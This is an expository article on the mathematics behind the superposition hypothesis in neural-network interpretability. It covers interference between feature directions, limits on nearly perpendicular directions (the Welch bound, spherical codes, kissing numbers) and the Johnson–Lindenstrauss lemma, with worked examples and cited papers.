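# The mathematics of superposition: near-orthogonal directions, random projection, compressed sensing and sparse coding

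## Features as directions, and why overlapping directions interfere

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces one value per neuron. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer can represent many more properties of the input than it has neurons, because each property has its own direction in the space of neuron values and the directions overlap a little. The idea matters most in interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally. If the hypothesis is right, inspecting neurons one at a time will not reveal the properties that the network represents.

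Whether such a scheme can work is largely a mathematical question, and mathematicians had answered much of it before anyone asked it about neural networks. The relevant results all build on the same piece of linear algebra. They come from high-dimensional geometry, random projection, compressed sensing (recovering a long signal from a few measurements) and sparse coding (describing data as combinations of a few elements from a large collection).

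### The additive model

In a layer with d neurons, each neuron's activation on a given input is a single number, and the d activations together form the activation vector h, a point in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French" or "the image contains a dog", that the layer may represent by a number. The value of feature i is xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is inactive.

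No existing definition of "feature" settles every case. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. The mathematics can mostly avoid the problem because it takes a list of m features as given.

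What the model does assume is a rule for turning feature values into activations. Each feature has a feature direction wᵢ, a vector with d entries, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

The m directions form the columns of a d-by-m matrix W, called the dictionary, so the sum can be written as h = Wx. Although h is linear in the feature values x, a feature value such as that of "the text is in French" can depend on the text in an arbitrarily complicated way.

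*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that real activations approximately take this form. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues give an architectural reason to expect the hypothesis to hold. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of activations, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

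### Why the directions must overlap

The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is zero when the vectors are perpendicular, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them. From here on, feature directions have length 1 unless noted otherwise. The Gram matrix WᵀW is the m-by-m table of the inner products of all pairs of feature directions, with ones on the diagonal and the overlaps between different directions off it. The largest overlap, ignoring sign, is the coherence μ.

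Perpendicular directions have zero overlap, but a d-dimensional space holds at most d of them. To see why, suppose that some combination c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ of perpendicular directions equals zero. Taking the inner product with wᵢ removes every term except the i-th, so cᵢ = 0. This holds for every i, so the directions are linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors. If a d-dimensional layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must therefore overlap.

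A second, more serious consequence is that different feature values can produce the same activation vector when m exceeds d. The equation Wz = 0 then places only d conditions on m unknowns, so it has nonzero solutions, and adding one of them to the feature values leaves the activation vector unchanged. No decoding method can distinguish the two cases from the activation vector alone. Elhage and colleagues build their formal definition on the same fact, saying that a linear representation exhibits superposition when WᵀW is not invertible. Any scheme that packs more than d features into d neurons therefore has to rely on further knowledge about x, usually the assumption that x is sparse. Most texts are not in French and most images contain no dog, so perhaps only k of the m features are active on any one input, with k far below m. A vector with at most k nonzero entries is called k-sparse.

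### The interference formula

To read feature i from the activations, take the inner product of h with a probe vector vᵢ, scaled so that ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩ = 1. Substituting the sum for h gives

⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ, summing over all j ≠ i.

The reading is the true value plus interference, with one interference term for each other active feature. The simplest probe is the feature direction itself, which makes the coefficients the entries in row i of the Gram matrix. If k features are active with values between −1 and 1, an inactive feature has a false reading of at most kμ. The error therefore stays small when overlaps are small and few features are active, however many features there are in total.

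A better probe can sometimes remove the interference. Take two directions in the plane, (1, 0) and (1/2, √3/2), which are 60 degrees apart and have inner product 1/2. The probe (1, −1/√3) is perpendicular to the second direction and has inner product 1 with the first, so it reads the first feature exactly. Such a probe exists whenever a feature's direction is not a linear combination of the others. When m is greater than d, at least some features fail that condition, and any probe that reads one of them also responds to other features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore distinguishes the Gram matrix of feature directions from the table of inner products between probes and feature directions. Only the second determines the error of a linear readout, which is one fixed matrix that estimates all the feature values.

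When features are correlated, interference can help to reconstruct them. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on records of which words occur in passages of text. They found that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", because the two words tend to appear together and the network had given them overlapping directions. In the extreme case, correlations confine the feature values to a d-dimensional subspace. A linear readout can then recover every value exactly using directions shorter than length 1, and the interference supplies the part of each value that the feature's own term leaves out. Much of the classical picture of superposition concerns sparse, weakly correlated features, for which interference does behave like noise.

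### Three colours in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Let d = 2 and m = 3, and let the features be the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each between 0 and 1. Give red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so that the three are 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, and the Gram matrix is

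| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| green | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| blue | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The coherence is 1/2, the smallest possible for three unit vectors in the plane. Each row sums to zero because the three directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours does not move the point in the plane. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon pink, (1, 2/3, 2/3), both go to (1/3, 0), because the pink is the dark red with 2/3 of every colour added. White and black both go to the origin.

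Two numbers are enough to determine all three amounts if we allow only colours in which at most two amounts are above zero, which excludes salmon and white. If two different allowed colours shared a point, they would differ by the same amount t > 0 of red, green and blue. The one with more of everything would then have at least t of each, so it would have three active features, which is not allowed. This argument requires the amounts to be non-negative as well as sparse. If negative amounts were possible, red plus green, (1, 1, 0), would share its point with (0, 0, −1).

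Although the point determines the colour, some ways of reading the point give the wrong colour. For pure red, (1, 0, 0), probing with the feature directions gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and here it removes all the interference. For red with some green, (1, 0.4, 0), the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so ReLU sets the green to zero too. Subtracting the smallest reading from all three and multiplying the results by 2/3 gives the correct values of 1, 0.4 and 0. This rule relies on at least one colour being absent. It is a simple sparse decoder, a nonlinear method that looks for the sparse set of features that explains a given activation vector.

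Sharing a neuron between features can reduce error despite the interference, provided the features are rarely active. Shi and colleagues show this for a single neuron and two on–off features, each active independently with probability p. The features have directions +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂, and a positive activation is read as the first feature and a negative one as the second. This reading fails only when both features are on and cancel, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the neuron instead represents only one feature, and the other is always read as absent, the error is p. When p is 1 per cent, sharing the neuron cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. When p is one half, the two errors are equal. A linear readout cannot achieve these gains, because it captures at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

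### Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition

Interest in superposition grew partly out of the puzzle of why a single neuron often responds to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are common. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to automatically label the roughly 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2, in which short descriptions explained more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

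Superposition would explain polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features. If there are more features than neurons, and every feature affects at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular, the Gram matrix is still the identity, and each feature can be read without error. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets this case aside as trivial because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. Unlike the overlaps between feature directions, polysemanticity depends on which axes one measures along.

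Some layers do give features a reason to line up with the neurons. Where the network applies ReLU or a similar function to each neuron separately, the neuron axes are special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. Even in these layers, polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons will look like mixtures of x and y, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. The post doesn't demonstrate such a case in a real model, and it grants that superposition probably accounts for a good share of the polysemanticity that researchers see. Still, a count of polysemantic neurons cannot establish that m exceeds d.

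### Where the hypothesis came from

The earliest version that Elhage and colleagues knew of concerned words with several meanings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the embedding of "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses (clothing, a drawn match, and so on) would have if each were a separate word, with weights given by how often each sense occurs. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into single artificial words and retraining. The cosine similarity between the learned and predicted vectors was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs, and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary. They then used sparse coding to find a shared set of directions, and settled on m ≈ 2,000 directions in a space of d = 300 dimensions, with at most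 k = 5 directions per word.

Olah and colleagues extended the word "superposition" to vision models. They found a neuron in InceptionV1 that cleanly detected cars, but the next layer spread the car feature across neurons that mainly detected dogs. Their suggested explanation was that sharing saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place in an image.

Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in small networks whose features they had chosen. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This shows that training can produce superposition. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge,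 it is much weaker evidence about large models, because nobody knows their true features.

The same paper cited the large number of almost perpendicular vectors in high-dimensional spaces as one reason to find the hypothesis plausible, and compressed sensing as another. It also noted that its toy networks decode with far simpler methods than compressed sensing algorithms can use.

The additive model raises four questions. The first is how many directions fit into d dimensions if no two may overlap by more than μ. High-dimensional geometry gives the answer. The second is what is preserved when a projection compresses m numbers into d. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, answers this for distances. The third, which is the problem of compressed sensing, is how to tell from h and W which features are active and how strongly. The fourth is how to find the directions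 from the activations alone, since W is also unknown in a trained network. Sparse coding addresses this problem, as do its recent descendants, sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations as combinations of a few learned directions.

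## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space

Exactly d perpendicular directions fit in d dimensions. If any two directions may overlap by up to μ, the number that fit can stay close to d, grow like a power of d, or grow exponentially with d. The growth depends on how μ compares with 1/√d, the typical overlap between two random directions.

### Random directions

Fix a unit vector u in d dimensions and choose a second unit vector v uniformly at random. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can take u to be (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average. The average of ⟨u, v⟩² is therefore 1/d, and the typical size of ⟨u, v⟩ is about 1/√d. In the plane this is 0.71, and two random directions are rarely close to perpendicular. In 12,288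 dimensions, the width of the language model GPT-3, it is 0.009, so the angle is typically within about half a degree of 90°.

To pack many directions together, we also need to know how often an overlap comes out much larger than this. The calculation is simplest for vectors whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d, with the signs set by fair coin flips. These vectors have length exactly 1, and the inner product of two of them is (X₁ + … + X_d)/d, where each X is independently +1 or −1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from zero:

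P(|⟨u, v⟩| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

The proof starts with a single coin flip X. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tX) is (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, which is at most exp(t²/2) because each term in its power series is at most the matching term in the series for exp(t²/2). The flips are independent, so the average of exp(t(X₁ + … + X_d)) is at most exp(dt²/2). A positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. The chance that the sum reaches dμ is therefore at most exp(dt²/2 − tdμ), which is smallest at t = μ, where it equals exp(−dμ²/2). Large negative overlaps are equally likely, so including them doubles the bound.

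A set of m vectors has m(m−1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair overlaps by μ or more is at most the sum of the chances for the separate pairs, which is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). If m is at most exp(dμ²/4), this sum is less than 1, so some choice of signs must give m vectors whose overlaps are all below μ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this construction to show that the number of features in a layer can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Fitting m directions takes about 4 ln(m)/μ² neurons, so at μ = 0.1, ten times as many directions require only about 920 more neurons.

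For d = 12,288 and μ = 0.1, the exponent dμ²/4 is 30.7 and the construction gives about 2 × 10¹³ directions, more than a billion per neuron. Halving μ to 0.05 divides the exponent by four, and the guaranteed number of directions falls to about 2,200, fewer than the 12,288 neuron axes, which are exactly perpendicular. The construction guarantees more directions than there are axes only when μ exceeds 2√(ln(d)/d), about 0.055 here.

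The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with d if μ is held fixed. In a layer of given width, the exponent is proportional to dμ², so it is large only if μ is well above 1/√d.

Some of the shortfall at μ = 0.05 comes from the proof, which discards the whole set of vectors if any pair overlaps too much. It is better to draw extra vectors and remove one from each pair that overlaps too much. With N vectors, the expected number of such pairs is below N² exp(−dμ²/2). If N = exp(dμ²/2)/2, at least exp(dμ²/2)/4 vectors remain on average, which is roughly the square of the earlier count.

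| Largest overlap μ | μ as a multiple of 1/√d | Directions if the whole draw must succeed | Directions after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 2,200 | 1.2 million |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2 × 10¹³ | 10²⁶ |
| 0.2 | 22 | 2 × 10⁵³ | 10¹⁰⁶ |

All the figures are for d = 12,288. Discarding helps a great deal at 0.05, but at 0.02 random choice is no use even with careful discarding.

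### The Welch bound

Random constructions give a lower limit on how many directions fit. Upper limits come from the Gram matrix, and Shi and colleagues derive the best-known one from its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its own axes. The eigenvalues sum to m, the sum of the diagonal entries, and at most d of them are nonzero because the directions lie in d dimensions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d numbers that sum to m have squares that sum to at least m²/d, with equality only when the numbers are all the same.

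The squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. The diagonal contributes m to that sum, so the overlaps must supply the rest:

Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d, summing over all i ≠ j.

This sum has m(m−1) terms, and the largest is at least as big as the average. Taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

For the three colours in the plane, the bound is 1/2, which is exactly their overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it the Welch–Rankin bound, crediting Robert Rankin's 1955 work as well as Lloyd Welch's from 1974.

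Solving the Welch bound for m gives m ≤ d(1 − μ²)/(1 − dμ²) when dμ² < 1. If μ² = 1/(2d), this becomes m ≤ 2d − 1, so a layer of 12,288 neurons can hold at most 24,575 directions if no overlap may exceed 0.0064. At μ² = 0.9/d, the limit is about 10d. Once μ reaches 1/√d, the denominator is zero and the Welch bound no longer limits the number of directions.

Rankin also solved a one-sided version of the problem, which limits only positive inner products. This version applies if a ReLU removes negative interference. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have no positive inner products among them, and taking both directions along each of d perpendicular axes achieves this maximum. In the plane, the two opposite pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues are an example. Adding a fifth direction forces at least one inner product to be positive, and in their pentagon neighbouring directions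 have an inner product of 0.31.

### Equiangular tight frames

A set of directions meets the Welch bound exactly when both inequalities in the derivation become equalities. The d nonzero eigenvalues must be equal, so that the directions cover the space evenly, and all the overlaps must have the same absolute size. Such a set is called an equiangular tight frame. The pentagon satisfies only the first condition. Its squared overlaps add up to 7.5, the minimum for five directions in a plane, but its overlaps have two different absolute sizes, 0.31 and 0.81, and the larger exceeds the Welch bound of 0.61.

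The simplest equiangular tight frames have d + 1 directions, which point from the centre of a regular simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on) to its corners. Any two of these directions have an overlap of size 1/d. In three dimensions, the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron form a larger frame, with overlaps of size 1/√5, or about 0.45.

No equiangular tight frame has more than d(d + 1)/2 directions. Each direction w gives a d-by-d table of products of its entries, wwᵀ, which is symmetric and so has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. The inner product of two such tables is the square of the inner product of their directions, so it is μ² for two different tables and 1 for a table with itself. If a combination of the tables with coefficients c₁, …, cₘ equals zero, its inner product with the i-th table is also zero, so (1 − μ²)cᵢ + μ²(c₁ + … + cₘ) = 0. This holds for every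 i, so the coefficients are all equal, and therefore all zero. The tables are thus linearly independent, and because they lie in a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2, there can be no more than that many. In three dimensions the limit is six, which the lines through opposite vertices of an icosahedron reach.

A frame of the maximum size in d dimensions has overlaps of 1/√(d + 2). In 12,288 dimensions, it would contain about 75.5 million directions with overlaps of about 0.009. No such frame exists, because above three dimensions a frame can reach the maximum size only if d + 2 is the square of an odd number, and 12,290 is not.

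Good arrangements are easier to find when the overlaps don't all have to be equal. When d is a power of 4, Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes, supply d/2 + 1 sets of d perpendicular directions, and directions from different sets overlap by exactly 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that gives 8.4 million directions with overlaps of at most 1/64, or about 0.016. A layer of 12,288 neurons can hold three copies on separate blocks of neurons, for about 25 million directions. The union bound guarantees only two or three random directions at that overlap, so the small number at small μ reflects the limits of random choice rather than of the space.

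### From polynomial to exponential

The tables of products also give upper limits in the range where the Welch bound gives none. Raising every entry of the Gram matrix to the p-th power leaves the diagonal entries at 1 and shrinks the overlaps from μ to μᵖ. The result is also a Gram matrix, of vectors that list the products of p coordinates of each direction. When d is much larger than p, there are about dᵖ/p! different products, and this number replaces d in the Welch argument.

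With p = 2 and μ = 1/√d, this gives at most (d + 1)² directions, about twice as many as Kerdock codes achieve. For any fixed multiple of 1/√d, some fixed p works, so the number of directions is at most a power of d. If μ stays fixed while d grows, p has to grow too, and the upper bound becomes exponential in d.

Noga Alon proved the general result in 2003. In the form that Garg and colleagues use, any m-by-m matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than μ in absolute value, where μ lies between 1/√m and 1/2, has rank at least a constant times ln(m)/(μ² ln(1/μ)). A Gram matrix of m directions in d dimensions has rank at most d, so ln(m) is at most a constant times dμ² ln(1/μ). Random vectors with discarding achieve an ln(m) of about dμ²/2, which is smaller than this bound by a factor of order ln(1/μ). Alon's theorem does not require the matrix to be symmetric, so it also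 covers readouts whose probe vectors differ from the feature directions.

| Overlap allowed | Growth in the number of directions | Example for d = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|
| √(c/d), with c below 1 | Linear: at most about d/(1 − c) | At most 24,575 at μ = 0.0064 |
| A fixed multiple of 1/√d, at least 1/√d | Polynomial: at most a power of d | At least 25 million at μ = 0.016 |
| Fixed while d grows | Exponential: exponent at least about dμ²/2 | At least 10²⁶ at μ = 0.1 |

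### Spherical codes and the advance of 2026

Geometers and coding theorists have long studied the same problem under the name of spherical codes. A spherical code is a set of points on the unit sphere in which any two different points have an inner product of at most s. A set of m feature directions with coherence μ, together with their opposites, forms a spherical code of 2m points with s = μ, so every upper bound on the size of such a code also limits m.

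The most famous case is s = 1/2, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The size of the largest code is then the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 1694 Isaac Newton held that the answer in three dimensions was 12, while David Gregory suspected 13. Newton was right, but the first proof came only in 1953. Mathematicians know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. They are still improving the best known arrangements in other dimensions. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) found larger arrangements in all thirteen dimensions.

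In high dimensions, the standard lower bound comes from a greedy procedure that adds points until no more fit. The caps of forbidden positions around the chosen points then cover the whole sphere, so the number of points is at least the area of the sphere divided by the area of one cap. This ratio grows roughly like (1 − s²)^(−d/2), which for small s is close to exp(ds²/2), the same exponent as for random vectors with discarding. According to *Exponential decay of intersection volume with applications on list-decodability* (2021), the bound went more than six decades without any improvement. Jenssen, Joos and Perkins then improved it by a factor proportional to d in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2018), without changing the exponent.

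Most upper bounds rely on a method due to Philippe Delsarte. It uses a polynomial F that is zero or negative at every inner product the code allows between different points. There must also be a constant f₀ > 0 such that, for any N points on the sphere, the sum of F(⟨x, y⟩) over all ordered pairs, including each point with itself, is at least f₀N². In a code of N points, the pairs of a point with itself contribute N·F(1) to the sum and the other pairs contribute nothing positive, so f₀N² ≤ N·F(1), and N is at most F(1)/f₀. The Welch bound is a simple case, with F(t) = t² − μ² for overlaps between −μ and μ. The eigenvalue argument shows that the squared inner products add up to at least N²/d, so f₀ = 1/d − μ², and F(1)/f₀ is the limit on m found above.

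With better polynomials, Kabatiansky and Levenshtein obtained in 1978 an upper bound whose leading term is exp(Hd), where

H = (1 + a) ln(1 + a) − a ln(a), with a = ½(1/√(1 − s²) − 1).

For s = 0.1, H is about 0.0176, while the exponent of the greedy lower bound is about 0.0050 per dimension.

Nobody improved on the exponent H across the full range of s until August 2026, when an internal OpenAI model lowered it for every s between 0 and 1. The proof appears in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. The older argument can be stated as attaching a vector in a large auxiliary space to each point of the code. The new argument attaches a subspace to each point, arranged so that a rotation taking one point to another also takes the first point's subspace to the second's. The resulting bound is proportional to the dimension of the auxiliary space divided by the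 dimension of the attached subspace, which can be exponentially large. A larger subspace requires a larger auxiliary space, which raises the bound. But in the parallel argument for binary codes, using a subspace with a small size parameter b lowers the exponent by order b ln(1/b), while enlarging the auxiliary space raises it by only order b.

Binary codes are closely related to the random vectors above. Words of zeros and ones correspond to vectors with entries ±1/√d, and two words that differ in a fraction δ of their positions have an inner product of 1 − 2δ. The classical limit on such codes is the 1977 MRRW bound, named after McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and the same Welch. Alrabiah and Guruswami improved it at the same time as OpenAI, using a seemingly unrelated argument about quantum communication channels. *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (Barg, 2026) shows that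 the two results are the same bound and that both proofs amount to packing subspaces. According to Barg, the improvement was too small to detect with the precision available to an earlier numerical study, which had suggested that the 1977 bound was the best that Delsarte's method could give.

The size of the improvement depends on the overlap. For kissing numbers, the upper bound falls from about 2^(0.4009d) to 2^(0.3966d), while the lower bound is about 2^(0.2075d). At s = 0.1 the change is tiny. *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (2026) lists the first level of OpenAI's bound as 0.017589 per dimension, compared with 0.017595 from the 1978 formula. In 12,288 dimensions, that lowers the leading term by about 7 per cent. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, the largest number of directions with overlaps of at most 0.1 is between 10²⁶ and 10⁹⁴.

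Nobody knows where in that range the true value lies, or whether the best arrangements are exponentially larger than random ones. Delsarte's method alone may not settle the question. *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* determines the exact exponent that the method can reach on the sphere, and finds that a different bound by Kominers has a strictly smaller exponent for kissing numbers.

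### Small overlaps can add up

The open problem makes little practical difference for superposition, because 10²⁶ directions are already far more than a layer could use. Interference between active features is a tighter constraint. When k features are active at once, it can reach kμ, so at μ = 0.1, ten active features could make an inactive one appear fully active. Shi and colleagues point out that separating each pair of directions does not guarantee that the features can be recovered from a sum.

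In four dimensions, no two of the four coordinate axes and the four mutually perpendicular directions ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1) overlap by more than 1/2. But the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) is both the sum of the first two axes and the sum of ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1), so which pair was added cannot be determined from the vector alone.

The same construction works in 4,096 dimensions, where the second set of directions has entries of ±1/64. The largest overlap among the 8,192 directions is only 0.016, which is excellent by the pairwise measure. But there are 64 axes whose sum equals the sum of 64 directions from the second set, so two sets of 64 active features with no features in common can produce the same activation vector.

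## Random projection and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

When two different sets of active features produce the same activation vector, the dictionary has shrunk the distance between two inputs to zero. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved a lemma that limits how often a random dictionary does this. For any list of inputs chosen before the projection is drawn, even a very long one, a random projection into relatively few dimensions keeps the distance between every pair almost unchanged.

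### The statement and its proof

Take N points in a space of any dimension m, and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. The lemma guarantees a linear map W into d dimensions, with d about ln(N)/ε² up to a constant factor, such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

(1 − ε)|x − y|² ≤ |Wx − Wy|² ≤ (1 + ε)|x − y|²

where |x| is the length of x. In the setting of superposition, each point is a list of m feature values, W is the dictionary and Wx is the activation vector. The original dimension m does not appear in the formula for d.

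In *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, Dasgupta and Gupta (2003) project onto a random subspace. The argument is slightly simpler if the entries of W are instead independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. It starts with a single vector u of length 1. Each coordinate of Wu is a sum of independent normal numbers, so it is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The squared length |Wu|² is therefore the average of d squared standard normal numbers, and its expected value is 1.

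To bound the chance that it strays from 1, we can use the same exponential trick as for coin flips. If X is a standard normal number and t is below 1/2, the average of exp(tX²) is 1/√(1 − 2t). The chance that |Wu|² reaches 1 + ε is then at most (1 − 2t)^(−d/2) exp(−td(1 + ε)). The best choice of t is ε/(2(1 + ε)), which gives

P(|Wu|² ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ ((1 + ε)e^(−ε))^(d/2) ≤ exp(−(d/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)).

The same calculation with negative t shows that |Wu|² falls to 1 − ε with probability at most exp(−dε²/4), which is smaller still.

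The second step is a union bound over pairs. Because W is linear, Wx − Wy = W(x − y), so preserving the distance between two points means preserving the length of one vector. If

d ≥ 4 ln(N)/(ε²/2 − ε³/3),

each of the two failures has probability at most 1/N². There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that any of them fails is at most 1 − 1/N. Some W must therefore work for all pairs at once. A success probability of 1/N is poor, but making d half as large again raises it to at least 1 − 1/N.

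For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 11,842 dimensions for a million points and 17,763 for a billion. The guarantee concerns squared distances, so a tolerance of 10 per cent keeps the distances themselves within about 5 per cent. If the distances can be off by 10 per cent, about 3,500 dimensions are enough for a million points.

### Why the rate cannot be improved

Johnson and Lindenstrauss knew that the logarithm of N was unavoidable, but the best dependence on ε remained open for three decades. Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, proved that for some sets of points, no linear map can improve on the lemma's bound by more than a constant factor. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, extended the result to nonlinear maps for every ε down to roughly 1/√N or 1/√m, whichever is larger.

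Their proof counts point sets. Choose a set S of about 1/(256ε²) coordinates and let y be the vector of length 1 with equal entries on S and zeros elsewhere. Its inner product with a coordinate vector is 16ε if that coordinate belongs to S and 0 if it doesn't. Any map that satisfies the lemma changes these inner products by at most 4ε, so one can still recover S from the images. A point set containing many such vectors can be chosen in an enormous number of ways, more than the number of distinguishable arrangements of points in a space with too few dimensions. These vectors are sparse, so restricting the inputs to sparse ones would not by itself avoid the bound.

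For smaller ε, the exact rate was unknown until August 2026. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that a linear map needs only about ln(2 + ε²N)/ε² dimensions, which matches a lower bound by Alon and Klartag. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol produced the central construction, which repeatedly halves the dimension by a random walk instead of drawing W all at once. When the error for some pair reaches a set limit, the walk continues only in directions that leave that error fixed. A walk among symmetric r-by-r matrices has about r²/2 directions, so it can continue even after the errors of many pairs are fixed, whereas the union bound requires that no pair's error is ever too large. For a million points and ε = 0.1, the logarithm falls only from 13.8 to 9.2, and the unknown constants matter more than this reduction. The gain becomes large when ε is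 close to 1/√N.

### Nearly perpendicular directions as a corollary

Feature directions enter when the points are the m coordinate vectors, each of which represents a single feature active at strength 1, together with the origin. The image of the i-th coordinate vector is the i-th column of W, the feature direction wᵢ. Distances to the origin are lengths, so every |wᵢ|² is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Two coordinate vectors are at squared distance 2, so |wᵢ − wⱼ|² is between 2(1 − ε) and 2(1 + ε). From

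2⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ = |wᵢ|² + |wⱼ|² − |wᵢ − wⱼ|²

it follows that the inner product is at most 2ε in size. Dividing by the two lengths, whose product is at least 1 − ε, turns this into a statement about the angle θ between the directions:

|cos θ| ≤ 2ε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.1 the overlap is at most 0.22, and every angle is between 77 and 103 degrees. If ε instead measures the relative error in the lengths, the errors in their squares are about twice as large and the overlap can reach about 4ε. The LessWrong post *some costs of superposition* gives (2 + √2)ε, or about 3.4ε, which is correct for an absolute error of ε in every length.

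Solving for m again gives a number of directions that grows exponentially with d. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction written for mathematicians, presents the count this way, and Elhage and colleagues also cite the lemma for it. However, the lemma gives a much looser bound than applying the union bound directly to inner products. For a million directions with overlaps of at most 0.22, the lemma requires 11,842 neurons, while the direct bound requires about 1,100.

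The coordinate vectors are also easier to embed than the lemma's worst case. According to Larsen and Nelson's earlier paper, Reed–Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes, can embed them in about 1/ε² dimensions, without the lemma's logarithmic factor, once ε is smaller than some fixed negative power of m. The lemma's optimality therefore does not mean that random feature directions are optimal.

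### Mistaking the worst overlap for the typical one

For a million random directions in 11,842 dimensions, the lemma guarantees overlaps below 0.22. The largest overlap in an actual draw is about 0.07, and a typical one is 0.009. Estimates of how many features a layer can use depend heavily on which of these three numbers is chosen.

*Some costs of superposition* uses the lemma to estimate the typical interference between two features as √(8 ln(m)/d), for m features in d neurons. When k features are active, their contributions vary in sign and add up like a random walk, so the total interference is about √k times as large. Keeping the total below 1 requires k < d/(8 ln m). For a million features in 12,288 neurons, the interference per active feature is 0.095, and at most 111 features can be active.

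A commenter objected that the typical overlap of two random unit vectors is 1/√d, without the logarithm, which changes the limit to k < d. Another tested the formula on 100 features in 100 neurons, where it allows 2.7 active features, although 100 perpendicular directions fit without interference. The post's author agreed that the lemma bounds the largest overlap, and acknowledged having assumed that the typical overlap is of similar size.

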